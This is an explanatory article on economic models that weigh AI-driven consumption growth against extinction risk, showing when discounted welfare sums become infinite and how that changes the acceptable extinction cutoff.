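# Infinite welfare sums in economic models of AI growth and extinction risk

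## What do these models add up, and what do they ask about AI?

Economists have built a few models to weigh the faster consumption growth that artificial intelligence (AI) could bring against the chance that it causes human extinction. The models add up people's well-being over an endless series of future years, giving later years less weight, and compare the total with AI to the total without it. The total is finite under many ordinary assumptions, but if consumption grows fast enough, it is infinite and the comparison no longer works. This problem therefore arises in the same fast-growth cases that the models were built to judge.

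In the simplest version of the choice, from *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023), a planner who counts everyone's well-being equally decides whether to adopt AI. Without AI, consumption keeps growing at its usual pace and humanity survives. With AI, consumption grows much faster, but every human dies with probability δ at the moment of adoption. If humanity survives adoption, AI poses no further danger. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) makes the same comparison, where p(doom) is the informal name for the probability that AI wipes out humanity. It also studies risks that arrive later, such as extinction at a known date or a danger that grows as consumption rises.

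In both papers, extinction is bad only because it cuts off good years. Jones notes an odd consequence of this, which is that the planner treats a 10% chance that everybody dies exactly like the death of 10% of the population. Many people feel that the chance of extinction is worse, and a planner who agreed would accept less risk than these models allow.

### The welfare sum

These models add up flow utility, written u(c), which is the well-being per year of a person who consumes c. Consumption is all the goods and services a person uses up in a year, scaled so that today's average is 1.

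Later years count for less. The discount rate, ρ, is the yearly rate at which the weight on utility falls, so that utility t years from now carries a weight of e^(−ρt). At a rate of 2%, utility 35 years away counts for half as much as utility today, and utility a century away for about 14%. Weighting flow utility in this way and adding it up over all future time gives the welfare sum:

W = ∫₀^∞ e^(−ρt) u(c(t)) dt

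Population growth counteracts discounting, because more people later means more utility later. If the planner discounts each person's utility at 3% a year and the population grows at 1%, the total is the same as with a 2% rate and a constant population. Jones subtracts population growth from the discount rate in this way, as do Growiec and Prettner, and ρ here always means the resulting rate. The initial population multiplies the totals with and without AI equally, so it doesn't affect the choice.

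Growiec and Prettner try values from 0.2% to 5% for ρ, the rate at which future utility is discounted. They list several motives that ρ may reflect, including short-sightedness and people's fear that they, or humanity, may not be around later, but none of these determines the right value.

Growiec and Prettner take their infinite horizon from the standard planning framework of Frank Ramsey (1928), David Cass (1965) and Tjalling Koopmans (1965). A final date would need its own justification, and a planner who knew the date would run down the economy's machines and buildings before it came. In a study of extinction, setting a final date would also mean deciding in advance how much humanity had to lose. The infinite horizon usually causes no problems, because discounting makes years far enough away add almost nothing to total welfare.

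### What a year of life is worth

Both papers use a constant-curvature utility function, which economists know as constant relative risk aversion. In Jones's form it is

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), or u(c) = ū + ln c when γ = 1.

The curvature γ (Growiec and Prettner write θ) sets how fast the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer. At consumption c, one more unit is worth c^(−γ), so when consumption doubles, the value of a further unit falls by about 30% if γ is 0.5, by half if it is 1 and by three quarters if it is 2. γ also measures how much people dislike gambling with their consumption and how strongly they want to keep it even from year to year. Growiec and Prettner warn that it is far from obvious that a value estimated from such individual behaviour also fits humanity's attitude to extinction risk.

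Jones includes the constant ū so that life can have a higher utility than death. Utility has no natural zero, so he can set the utility of death, and therefore of extinction, to 0. Life must then have a utility above 0, which the consumption term alone does not guarantee. With γ = 2 and no constant, flow utility is −1/c, which is negative however rich people become, so the planner would prefer extinction. With log utility and no constant, life at today's consumption, which is set to 1, has a utility of ln 1 = 0, the same as death.

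How large should ū be? Jones fixes it with the value-of-life ratio, v(c), which is the value of one year of life measured in years of current consumption:

v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c) × c)

The numerator is the utility of being alive for a year. The denominator is a year's consumption, with every unit valued at the utility of the last one, u′(c). If utility were proportional to consumption, the ratio would be 1. It is normally higher because the first units a person consumes, which keep off hunger and cold, are worth much more than the last. At a ratio of 6, a person would give up about 6% of a year's consumption to avoid a 1% chance of losing that year.

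The evidence comes from what people pay for safety. If 10,000 people each pay $1,000 to remove a 1-in-10,000 risk of death, they pay $10 million in total to prevent one expected death. Economists call that sum the value of a statistical life. Jones starts from about $10 million for a 40-year-old American with 40 years left to live, or $250,000 per year of life. Annual consumption per person is around $40,000, so a year of life is worth roughly 6 years of consumption.

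That figure varies with the data used and from person to person. The US Department of Transportation puts the value of a statistical life at $14.2 million for 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012. Spread over the same 40 years, that is $355,000 a year, nearly 9 times Jones's consumption figure, though consumption has also risen since, which lowers the ratio. With a curvature of 2, a person who lives on half the American average has a ratio of only 2.5 and would take a bigger risk for the sake of growth.

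For a given γ, the ratio v determines ū. At today's consumption, c = 1, the constant-curvature function gives v = ū + 1/(1−γ), or v = ū in the log case (γ = 1). A ratio of 6 therefore requires ū = 4 when γ = 0.5, ū = 6 when γ = 1 and ū = 7 when γ = 2.

Growiec and Prettner make life better than death in a different way. Their flow utility is (C^(1−θ) − 1)/(1−θ), where C is consumption as a multiple of the minimum needed to stay alive and θ is the curvature. It is 0 at bare subsistence, the same as death, and positive above it. They don't need an extra constant, but they also can't adjust one to match the evidence on the value of life. The ratio of the value of a year of life to a year's consumption depends only on the curvature and on how far above subsistence people live. A ratio of 6 would put today's consumption at 7 times subsistence if the curvature is 2, and at about 400 times subsistence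 if utility is logarithmic. With a curvature of 0.5, the ratio stays below 2 at any level of consumption. Jones's constant can be set to match the evidence at each curvature, so it is the better choice for comparing curvatures.

### The extinction cutoff

The planner's decision now takes one line of algebra. Write W(without AI) and W(with AI) for the two welfare sums, the second on the supposition that humanity survives adoption. With probability δ it does not survive and the total is 0. The expected total from adopting AI is therefore (1 − δ) × W(with AI), and the planner adopts if this is larger than W(without AI). The two options are equally good at

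δ* = 1 − W(without AI) / W(with AI).

This is the extinction cutoff, the highest one-time probability of extinction at which adopting AI is still worthwhile. Growiec and Prettner reach the same condition for the case where a badly designed AI kills everyone at once.

Anything that multiplies both totals, like the size of the population, cancels out of their ratio, but the constant ū does not. A larger ū adds the same amount to both totals and brings the ratio closer to 1, so the planner takes less risk for growth when people value being alive more.

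The formula also requires both totals to be finite. Under steady growth and a positive discount rate ρ, they are finite only if ρ is greater than (1 − γ) times the growth rate.

### A benchmark economy

A benchmark economy makes it possible to try different methods on the same case. Consumption per person starts at 1 and grows 2% a year without AI and 10% a year with it. The discount rate is 2%, the value-of-life ratio is 6 and extinction has a utility of 0. Jones uses these values to calculate whether to adopt AI. Jones focuses mainly on curvatures of 1 and above, while Growiec and Prettner go down to 0.7. The benchmark uses a curvature of 1, one below 1 and one above 1.

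| Curvature γ | Flow utility u(c) | at c = 1 | at c = 10 | at c = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 + 2√c | 6 | 10.3 | 24 |
| 1 | 6 + ln c | 6 | 8.3 | 10.6 |
| 2 | 7 − 1/c | 6 | 6.9 | 6.99 |

All three functions are consistent with the ratio of 6. Their slopes are 1/√c, 1/c and 1/c², which all equal 1 at c = 1, where flow utility is 6, so v = 6/(1 × 1) = 6. People in the three versions of the economy therefore value life identically today, but their flow utility diverges as they get richer. A hundredfold rise in consumption takes 46 years at 10% growth and 230 years at 2%. It quadruples flow utility at a curvature of 0.5 but raises it by only a sixth at a curvature of 2, where flow utility can never exceed 7.

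The log case is the easiest to work through. Consumption after t years is e^(gt), where g is the growth rate, and the logarithm of that is just gt. Flow utility is therefore 6 + gt, a straight line. The discounted sum of a constant 6 is 6/ρ, and the discounted sum of gt is g/ρ², so

W = 6/ρ + g/ρ².

With ρ = 0.02, the constant part is 6/0.02 = 300. Growth of 2% adds 0.02/0.0004 = 50, for a total of 350 without AI. Growth of 10% adds 0.10/0.0004 = 250, for a total of 550 with AI. The cutoff is 1 − 350/550, or about 36%.

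Being alive at today's standard of living contributes 300 to the total in either future, which is most of the value. The total is 350 without AI and 550 with it, so the planner gains 200 by adopting AI if humanity survives. Adoption is worthwhile only if the risk of extinction is below 200/550, or about 36%. At a 20% risk, the expected total with AI is 0.8 × 550 = 440, which is more than 350, so the planner adopts it. At a 50% risk, the expected total is 275, and the planner declines.

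Accepting an extinction risk of more than one in three is startling, but the figure isn't an arithmetic error, since Jones gets 35% with a curvature just above 1. It depends little on the remote future, because years beyond the next two centuries supply about 3% of the total without AI and 5% with it. It depends more on the value of life. If the ratio were 9 instead of 6, the totals would be 500 and 700 and the cutoff would drop to 29%.

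### How fast might an economy with AI grow?

Growth of 10% a year is the low end of what this literature usually considers. Jones chose it as a generous assumption, five times the 2% that the United States has averaged for 150 years. Over 50 years, consumption multiplies by 2.7 at 2% growth and by nearly 150 at 10%.

Growth figures are higher in models where machines can do all the work, including the thinking, so people no longer limit output. Growiec and Prettner argue that output would eventually grow about as fast as the stock of computers and robots. They put this at 20–30% a year, based on the historical pace of Moore's Law, the long-run improvement in computer chips. They compare this with 1.75% without AI, and run their calculations for AI growth rates from 5% to 40%. Robin Hanson's 2001 model of an economy run by machine intelligence had already produced growth of roughly 40% a year,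 also tied to the speed at which computing improved.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, review Hanson's model along with later ones. They set the threshold for explosive growth at 30% a year, about ten times today's rate. In their simplest model, this growth comes from reinvestment. An economy can use its savings to build more AI workers, which it cannot do with human workers. The AI workers produce more output, part of which pays for still more AI workers. They estimate that the hardware to match one human worker would cost about $15,000. At that price, an economy that saves a fifth of its output grows by more than 30% a year, even without further technological progress.

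For the log-utility planner, the cutoff rises from the benchmark of 36% at 10% growth to 56% at 20%, 67% at 30% and 73% at 40%.

Economists disagree about whether growth will come near such rates. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) simulates full automation of software research with slight automation elsewhere, which leads within six years to a singularity, where output becomes infinite. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) projects that growth will reach only 2.5% by 2075 if past patterns continue, because the tasks that machines still do badly will hold back the rest. Economists surveyed for *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) forecast 3.5% growth even if AI overtakes people at most tasks by 2030. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas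 (2026) call rates above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and think 4–5% is a more reasonable baseline. If growth with AI stayed at 4.5% forever, the benchmark cutoff with log utility would be 15%.

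## When does the discounted sum become infinite?

In the benchmark economy, with a 2% discount rate and 10% annual growth, the welfare sum is 550 under log utility but infinite with a curvature of 0.5. It is infinite in the second case because flow utility eventually grows faster than its weight in the sum falls.

### Steady growth

With a curvature of 0.5, flow utility is 4 + 2√c. The constant 4, discounted at 2% a year forever, adds up to 4/0.02 = 200. Consumption grows 2% a year, so 2√c grows 1% a year. After discounting at 2%, this term starts at 2 and shrinks by 1% a year, which adds up to 2/0.01 = 200. The welfare sum without AI is therefore 400.

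With AI, consumption grows 10% a year and its square root grows 5%. The weight still falls 2% a year, so the weighted term grows 3% a year. It is 2 today, 40 after 100 years and about 800 after 200. The running total is 359 after 50 years, about 1,450 after 100 and 27,000 after 200. Each century adds more than all the earlier ones together, so the sum is infinite.

The same steps work for any curvature below 1. Consumption enters flow utility as c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), and if consumption grows at a steady rate g, this term grows at (1 − γ)g. Discounting takes off ρ, so the weighted term grows at (1 − γ)g − ρ. A quantity that shrinks at a constant rate has a finite sum over endless time, while one that holds steady or grows does not. The convergence condition is therefore

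ρ > (1 − γ)g.

If it holds and ρ is positive, the welfare sum is

W = ū/ρ + 1 / [(1 − γ)(ρ − (1 − γ)g)].

Jones derives an equivalent formula for curvatures above 1, where it works at any growth rate. Below 1, the formula can give a finite number even when the sum is infinite, as it does for 10% growth and a curvature of 0.5. The result there is 200 − 67 = 133, a third of the total without AI. Anyone who used that figure without checking that the sum is finite would wrongly conclude that faster growth makes people worse off.

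Dividing the condition by 1 − γ gives the growth rate that consumption must stay below, ρ/(1 − γ).

| Discount rate ρ | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.7 | γ = 0.9 | γ = 1 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.7% | 2% | no limit |
| 1% | 2% | 3.3% | 10% | no limit |
| 2% | 4% | 6.7% | 20% | no limit |
| 3% | 6% | 10% | 30% | no limit |
| 5% | 10% | 16.7% | 50% | no limit |

The discounted sum is also infinite when growth is exactly at the limit. In the benchmark with γ = 0.5 and 4% growth, the weighted term stays at 2 forever, so the sum grows by 200 every century.

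Many of these limits are lower than the growth rates that economists associate with full automation. With a curvature of 0.7 and a discount rate of 3%, the sum is infinite if growth is 10% or higher, and Growiec and Prettner expect 20–30%. Some cells in their tables therefore contain words instead of numbers. In the top row, even the 1.75% growth they assume without AI makes the sum infinite if the curvature is 0.7.

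The table also shows that it is hard to make the sum finite by adjusting the inputs slightly. At 30% growth and a curvature of 0.5, the discount rate would have to be above 15%, which would make utility five years away count for less than half as much as utility today. If the discount rate stays at 2%, the curvature must be above 1 − ρ/g, which gets closer to 1 as growth gets faster. This minimum is 0.8 for 10% growth and 0.93 for 30%.

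The sum grows without bound as the growth rate approaches the limit. In the benchmark with γ = 0.5, it is 400 at 2% growth, 600 at 3%, 1,000 at 3.5% and 4,200 at 3.9%. The increase comes from ever more distant years. The consumption term accumulates half of its contribution within 69 years at 2% growth, but this takes more than 1,380 years at 3.9%. A model can therefore satisfy the convergence condition and still give an answer that depends almost entirely on the very distant future.

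Whether the sum is finite depends only on the long-run growth rate. A few decades of 10% growth followed by 2% growth forever would make the sum larger but still finite.

### Curvatures of 1 and above

Log utility has no upper bound as consumption rises, but its discounted sum is finite at any steady growth rate as long as ρ is positive. Flow utility, 6 + gt, rises by the same amount every year, while discounting shrinks the weight on it by a constant percentage. At 10% growth, the discounted value of gt peaks at 1.8 in year 50 and falls to about 0.002 by year 500.

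The sum is 6/ρ + g/ρ², which is finite for every g. Even if consumption grew at 100% a year forever, the benchmark total would be 300 + 2,500 = 2,800. Growiec and Prettner's sums with log utility are all finite for the same reason, even with AI growth of 40% and a discount rate of 0.2%.

The sum can be finite even when utility is unbounded. Growiec and Prettner treat a curvature of 1 as the main dividing line, because utility is unbounded at or below it and bounded above it. That line matters a great deal for how much risk the planner accepts. But the sum is still finite with log utility (a curvature of 1) at any steady rate of growth. In the benchmark, it is also finite with a curvature of 0.9 at growth below 20%, and with a curvature of 0.5 at growth below 4%.

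When the curvature γ is above 1, growth cannot make the sum infinite. The benchmark function for γ = 2 is 7 − 1/c, so flow utility rises toward a ceiling of 7 as consumption grows, and faster growth only makes it approach 7 faster. The sum is 325 with 2% growth and about 342 with 10%, and no growth rate can raise it above 7/0.02 = 350.

The discount rate must still be positive. If ρ were zero, the sum would be infinite for an endless run of years at a flow utility of 7, or even at 6 with no growth. This is easy to overlook because in an ordinary saving problem, economists can drop any constant from flow utility, since it adds the same amount to every plan and doesn't change which is best. In a model of extinction, the constant has to stay because it makes life better than death, and its sum, ū/ρ, is finite only if ρ is above zero.

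### Interest rates

The convergence condition has a close counterpart in financial markets. Suppose that somebody gives up one unit of consumption today and invests it at an interest rate r. After t years the investment has grown to e^(rt) units. By then the person is richer, so each unit is worth less to them than it is today, by a factor of e^(−γgt), and discounting reduces its value by a further e^(−ρt). The exchange breaks even if

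r = ρ + γg.

When the population is constant, r = ρ + γg is the interest rate at which people have no wish to change how much they save. If they expect to get richer quickly, they have less reason to save, so borrowers must offer a higher rate. Subtracting g from both sides gives r − g = ρ − (1 − γ)g. The right-hand side is positive exactly when the convergence condition holds, so the condition is equivalent to r > g.

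The interest rate r also determines the present value of future consumption. A unit of consumption t years away is worth e^(−rt) units today, and consumption by then is e^(gt) units, so the total value of future consumption is 1/(r − g) if r is greater than g and infinite otherwise. The table gives the values for the benchmark economy, in years of today's consumption.

| Curvature γ | r at 2% growth | Value of future consumption | r at 10% growth | Value of future consumption |
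|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3% | 100 years | 7% | infinite |
| 1 | 4% | 50 years | 12% | 50 years |
| 2 | 6% | 25 years | 22% | 8.3 years |

The welfare sum and the market value of future consumption become infinite together because, apart from constants, both add up the term e^(−ρt) × c^(1−γ). The market price of a unit of consumption is the utility it adds, c^(−γ), so c units are worth c^(1−γ) before discounting. With a curvature of γ = 2, faster growth lowers the market value of future consumption, because the interest rate rises more than the growth rate.

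Even if the interest rate is above the growth rate today, the discounted sum may become infinite if AI raises growth. With a utility curvature of 0.5, each extra percentage point of growth raises the interest rate by only half a point. If the interest rate is one point above the growth rate at 2% growth, the two are equal at 4% growth.

At 10% growth, the assumptions are also hard to reconcile. The interest rate is 7%, and nobody who earns 7% on their savings can pay for consumption that grows 10% a year forever, so this combination cannot be an equilibrium in a model where people choose how much to save. Jones's planner avoids the problem because that model takes growth as given.

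Textbooks typically assume that the discounted sum is finite. Acemoglu (2016), in *14.452 Economic Growth*, a set of lecture slides for graduate students at MIT, derives the condition for this from the requirement that the present value of capital in the far future must shrink to zero. Households that violated this requirement would accumulate wealth they never spent. With n for population growth and θ for curvature, the condition is ρ − n > (1 − θ)g, or equivalently r > g + n, where g + n is the growth rate of total output. Acemoglu notes that it adds to the usual requirement on the discount rate only when θ is below 1. At observed growth rates, the condition is easy to satisfy. With 2% growth and θ = 0.5, for example, it holds whenever ρ − n is above 1%.

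### Population growth and the origins of the condition

Acemoglu's ρ is the discount rate before population growth is subtracted, and subtracting it lowers the limit on consumption growth. Suppose the benchmark's 2% is a 3% discount rate minus 1% population growth. With a curvature of 0.5, the sum is then finite if consumption per person grows by less than 4% a year. If the population grew 2% a year instead, the net rate would be 1% and the limit would be 2%, so the benchmark path without AI would also have an infinite sum. With population growth of 3%, the sum would be infinite even if consumption per person never grew.

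AI could change the net discount rate directly by helping people live longer. Jones considers an AI that cuts the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year while the birth rate stays the same. Population growth then rises by half a percentage point, and the net discount rate falls by the same amount. In one set of calculations, Jones places more weight on the future and has to choose numbers that keep the net rate with AI just above zero, at 0.05%. As that rate approaches zero, the welfare sum with AI goes to infinity while the sum without AI stays finite. This happens even with bounded utility, because at a net rate of zero the number of people alive grows as fast as the weight on each of them falls.

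The conflict between counting everyone and getting a finite answer is old. In *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning* (Pontifical Academy of Sciences, 1965), Koopmans looked for the best path of saving over an endless future. In the main model, technology is constant, the population grows, and the planner adds up utility per head. Koopmans found that no best path exists if the discount rate is negative, because the planner can always improve on a plan by waiting longer to enjoy the results of early saving. The case of a zero rate requires a device that Frank Ramsey introduced in 1928 to avoid an infinite total.

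Weighting utility per head by the size of a growing population has the same effect as a negative discount rate. The planner must then discount each person's utility just to offset population growth. Koopmans concluded that there seems to be no way to give equal weight to everyone who will ever live if the population grows indefinitely. He thought the endless future imposes "mathematical limits on the autonomy of ethical thought". A planner who believes on moral grounds that people born later matter just as much may therefore have no best plan to choose.

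Malinvaud, in the same volume, reached a stricter result that is more directly relevant to AI. Koopmans had assumed that extra machines become less and less useful when there are too few workers to run them. Malinvaud examined an economy in which output is a fixed multiple of the capital stock, so extra machines are always as productive as the first. A best plan then exists only if the discount rate is above a positive minimum, perhaps around 10% a year. Malinvaud took this as a reason to account for the declining usefulness of extra capital in any long-run plan, unless the planner discounts the future heavily.

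Full automation would remove that decline, at least in Growiec and Prettner's model, where output then rises in step with the stock of computers and robots, as in Malinvaud's special case. Suppose such an economy earned a net return of 30% on its machines and could reinvest as much as it liked. The condition for a best plan to exist, a technicality when workers are scarce, would then become a serious restriction. With a curvature of 0.5, the discount rate would have to be above 15%. At 2%, many different plans would have infinite totals.

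Koopmans also doubted whether growth theory should assume endless progress. He wrote that it was hard to judge, in the middle of a "scientific explosion", whether technology could improve forever. Faster discovery now, he thought, might mean slower discovery later, as the stock of useful knowledge neared completion. This doubt applies to every infinite sum that comes from steady growth, because the convergence condition concerns growth that never ends.

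### Growth that keeps speeding up

Some models of AI produce growth that accelerates without end, and log utility gives a finite sum only if the acceleration is slow enough. Suppose the growth rate starts at g₀ and itself rises at a rate of a per year. The logarithm of consumption is then (g₀/a)(e^(at) − 1), which eventually grows at the rate a. Flow utility with log utility grows at that rate too, while its weight falls at ρ, so the sum is finite only if a is below ρ. For the benchmark it is

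W = 6/ρ + g₀ / [ρ(ρ − a)].

If growth starts at 10% and a is 1%, the sum is 300 + 500 = 800, compared with 550 when growth stays at 10%. If a reaches 2%, the sum is infinite, even if growth starts at only 2%.

With an a of 2%, growth rises modestly at first, from 10% to 20% after 35 years and 40% after 70. The sum is infinite only if this acceleration never stops. After 350 years, the growth rate would be about 11,000% a year, and consumption would be a number with around 2,380 digits. The logarithm of that number is about 5,500, which discounting reduces to about 5. The weighted utility stays close to 5 in every later year.

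If the curvature γ is below 1, any steady rise in the growth rate, however small, makes the sum infinite, because growth eventually exceeds ρ/(1 − γ) and stays above it. A higher discount rate ρ only delays the crossing.

Growth of this kind might come from AI research. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) models a feedback loop in which better AI software speeds up the research that improves the software. If improvements feed back immediately and the feedback is strong enough, software quality reaches infinity at a finite date. If there is a fixed delay before an improvement starts to speed up research, software quality stays finite at every date, however short the delay. Its logarithm eventually grows exponentially, at a rate of (ln r)/D, where D is the delay and r here measures the strength of the feedback.

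Li and colleagues use r = 1.386 as an illustration. With a one-year delay, the logarithm of software quality then grows at 33% a year. Consumption might respond weakly to software, but if it rose with any fixed power of software quality, its logarithm would grow at the same rate, far above a discount rate of 2%. With these numbers, any delay shorter than about 16 years would prevent the singularity but leave the log-utility sum infinite.

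### Singularities

A singularity brings infinite consumption at a finite date, but the welfare sum up to that date is often still finite. Suppose consumption is c = 50/(50 − t), with a singularity in year 50. Growth starts at 2% a year, as in the benchmark without AI. Consumption reaches twice today's level in year 25, ten times in year 45 and a hundred times halfway through the last year.

With a curvature of 0.5, discounted utility up to the singularity totals about 234, compared with 205 over the same 50 years if growth stays at 2%. With log utility, the totals are 214 and 203. The differences are small because consumption is extreme only briefly, exceeding 10,000 times today's level for less than two days.

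More generally, let consumption be proportional to (t* − t)^(−k), where t* is the date of the singularity and a larger k means consumption rises more steeply near that date. If the curvature γ is below 1, the consumption term in flow utility is proportional to (t* − t)^(−k(1−γ)). The sum up to t* is finite if k(1 − γ) is below 1. In the example, k is 1 and γ is 0.5, so k(1 − γ) is 0.5 and the sum is finite. Log utility gives a finite sum up to t* for any k. The discount rate doesn't affect whether these sums are finite, because the period is finite and the discount weights stay above zero throughout it.

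The feedback loop that Li and colleagues study suggests how large k could be. Without a delay, the growth rate of software quality A is proportional to A^ε, where ε measures the strength of the feedback, and k = 1/ε. Their illustrative ε of 0.39 gives a k of about 2.6. If consumption rose in proportion to software quality, the sum up to the singularity would be finite for curvatures above 0.61, such as 0.7, but infinite at 0.5. Stronger feedback makes a finite sum more likely because the final surge is shorter.

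When the sum up to t* is finite, the total can be infinite only because of what the model assumes after t*. If consumption stays infinite and curvature is 1 or below, flow utility is also infinite, and even a brief period of it makes the sum infinite. If curvature is above 1, flow utility stays at its ceiling and the sum is finite. Jones places the singularity at the moment of adoption, so the entire future in that version of the model comes after t*.

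The growth equation does not describe what happens after t*. Chan and colleagues, who proposed the feedback loop that Li and colleagues analyse, regard infinite progress as the point where the model breaks down. That reading has a precedent. In 1960, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted a curve with k = 1 to two thousand years of world population and dated its singularity to Friday, 13 November 2026. Li and colleagues noted a month before that date that the world's population was still finite.

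The welfare sum can become infinite for two reasons. The first is that the years never end. With 10% growth and a curvature of 0.5, flow utility and the running total are finite at every date, and the sum is infinite only because it covers infinitely many years. A discount rate above 5% would make it finite. The second reason is that a finite stretch of time can already contain infinite utility. If consumption itself is infinite and utility is unbounded, no discount rate can make the sum finite, because any positive fraction of infinity is still infinite.

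Endless growth is harder to dismiss as a source of infinite sums than a singularity. Growiec and Prettner reject a literal singularity as physically impossible, which rules out an infinite level. But their own forecast of 20–30% growth still gives an infinite sum at every discount rate they try, if that growth continues forever and the curvature is 0.7.

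## What happens to the verdict on AI risk when a sum is infinite?

An infinite welfare sum can make the planner accept almost any risk of extinction or refuse even the smallest one, or it can leave the planner with no basis for choosing. The outcome depends on whether the sum is infinite with AI, without it, or in both cases. Growiec and Prettner's calculations include all three.

Growiec and Prettner compare a future without AI, where consumption grows 1.75% a year, with AI futures where it grows 5%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 40%. They repeat each comparison with discount rates of 0.2%, 1%, 3% and 5% and curvatures of 0.7, 1, 1.5 and 2. Infinite sums appear only at a curvature of 0.7. They prefer a curvature above 1, in line with most estimates from individual behaviour. They think a curvature of 1 or below partly captures the possibility that a few political leaders or heads of AI companies with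 an unusual tolerance for existential risk will decide for everyone.

### Immediate extinction

Suppose first that AI either kills everyone at once or brings fast growth forever. For a curvature of 0.7, Growiec and Prettner report these extinction cutoffs:

| Growth with AI | ρ = 0.2% | ρ = 1% | ρ = 3% | ρ = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | not defined | TAI | 40% | 22% |
| 10% | not defined | TAI | TAI | 56% |
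| 20% | not defined | TAI | TAI | TAI |
| 30% | not defined | TAI | TAI | TAI |
| 40% | not defined | TAI | TAI | TAI |

Only 3 of the 20 cells contain a number. Another 12 are marked "TAI", for transformative AI, which means that the planner adopts AI at any probability of extinction below 100%, because only the sum with AI is infinite. The other 5 are marked "not defined" because the sums with and without AI are both infinite.

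The convergence condition explains which cells are infinite. With a curvature of 0.7, the sum is finite only if the discount rate is above 0.3 times the growth rate. Without AI, the threshold is 0.525%, so the sum is infinite at a discount rate of 0.2% and finite at the other three. With AI, the threshold is 1.5% for 5% growth, 3% for 10% growth and 6% for 20% growth, so only three of the cells with AI are finite.

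One cell, with 10% growth and a 3% discount rate, is exactly on the boundary, and its sum is still infinite. Under the same assumptions, the cutoff would be 88% at 9% growth and 99% at 9.9%. The cutoff therefore rises smoothly toward 100% as growth approaches 10%, where the verdict becomes "TAI".

The three numbers depend on how much people value being alive. At this curvature, Growiec and Prettner's utility function makes a year of life worth at most 3.3 years of consumption. If it were worth 6 years, the benchmark ratio, the cutoff of 40% would fall to 28%. No ratio would change the cells that contain words, because a higher ratio adds only a finite amount to each sum.

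The benchmark economy with a curvature of 0.5 is another "TAI" case, with a sum of 400 without AI and an infinite sum with it. Suppose AI leaves humanity a one-in-a-million chance of survival. The running total with AI, multiplied by that chance, still passes 400 after about 520 years. With a one-in-a-billion chance, it takes about 750 years. Each further thousandfold cut in the chance of survival adds only about 230 years. Because the model has no last year, the total eventually passes 400 for any chance of survival above zero.

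This planner also has no reason to make AI safer, because the expected total is infinite whether the risk of extinction is 90% or 1%. Growiec and Prettner call for far more spending on AI safety, but they calculate the value of safety only for log utility, where all their sums are finite.

When both sums are infinite, comparing them cannot rank a future with AI against one without it, even if the AI carries no risk. Risk-free AI would make people richer at every date after the start, and Growiec and Prettner say that a planner always strictly prefers such a future. That judgement is reasonable, but the planner needs some basis for it other than the two totals.

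### Certain extinction at a later date

Growiec and Prettner also consider an AI that brings fast growth but is certain to end in human extinction in some later year. They calculate the earliest date of extinction that the planner would accept. With 30% growth and a curvature of 0.7, the two kinds of risk give these results:

| Discount rate | Highest acceptable chance of immediate extinction | Earliest acceptable date of certain extinction |
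|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | not defined | none ("no TAI") |
| 1% | anything below 100% | 36 years |
| 3% | anything below 100% | 20 years |
| 5% | anything below 100% | 16 years |

If AI makes extinction certain, the welfare sum with AI covers a limited number of years and is therefore finite. The sum without AI is infinite at a discount rate of 0.2%, so the planner refuses AI even if extinction is a billion years away.

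An infinite sum therefore favours whichever option keeps some chance of endless growth above the limit. When the risk is immediate, adopting AI keeps that chance as long as survival is possible, and the expected sum is infinite because any positive fraction of an infinite sum is infinite. When extinction is certain, adopting AI removes that chance.

The reversal occurs because extinction is certain, not because of when it happens. Growiec and Prettner also study an AI that may kill everyone immediately or, if it does not, may do so in year 50 because nobody can correct its goals. Humanity still has some chance of surviving both risks, so the "TAI" and "not defined" cells are the same as when immediate extinction is the only risk.

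Suppose AI brings 5% growth, the discount rate is 1%, and the only danger is extinction in year 50. If the probability of extinction is 99.9999%, the planner adopts AI, because the one-in-a-million chance of survival has an infinite welfare sum. But if extinction is certain, the planner refuses, because certain extinction is acceptable only if it is at least 144 years away.

In the benchmark economy with a curvature of 0.5, the planner abruptly begins to refuse AI when the discount rate falls to 1%. At a rate of 2%, the planner accepts certain extinction in exchange for 10% growth, provided extinction is at least 54 years away. That minimum rises to 96 years at a rate of 1.1% and to 150 years at 1.01%. At exactly 1%, the sum without AI is infinite, so the planner refuses however late extinction would come.

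### A risk that continues every year

A continuing risk can make an infinite sum finite. If humanity faces a constant yearly hazard m, the chance that it survives t years is e^(−mt). Utility in year t then has a weight of e^(−(ρ+m)t), as if the discount rate were ρ + m, and the convergence condition becomes

ρ + m > (1 − γ)g.

In the benchmark with a curvature of 0.5 and 10% growth, a hazard above 3% a year makes the sum with AI finite.

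Growiec and Prettner examine a hazard that rises with consumption toward a ceiling, and calculate the highest ceiling that the planner would tolerate. An approximate answer takes one step. With AI, the weighted consumption term grows at (1 − γ)g_AI − ρ − m, where g_AI is the growth rate with AI. Without AI, it grows at (1 − γ)g − ρ. Setting the two equal gives

m = (1 − γ)(g_AI − g).

The discount rate cancels out. The planner tolerates a hazard of roughly 1 − γ times the gain in growth, which at a curvature of 0.7 is 0.3 times the gain. The published ceilings are close to this:

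| Growth with AI | 0.3 × gain in growth | ρ = 1% | ρ = 3% | ρ = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.98% | 1.02% | 1.21% | 1.40% |
| 10% | 2.48% | 2.53% | 2.79% | 3.04% |
| 20% | 5.48% | 5.54% | 5.84% | 6.13% |
| 30% | 8.48% | 8.54% | 8.86% | 9.16% |
| 40% | 11.48% | 11.55% | 11.87% | 12.19% |

The published ceilings are slightly higher mainly because the hazard starts lower. Those safer early years make up more of the total when the discount rate is high.

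These answers are finite but still extreme. At 30% growth and a discount rate of 3%, the planner tolerates a hazard of almost 9% a year. Humanity would then survive about 11 years on average and have about a 1% chance of lasting 50. At a curvature of 1.5, the planner tolerates about a thousandth of that hazard.

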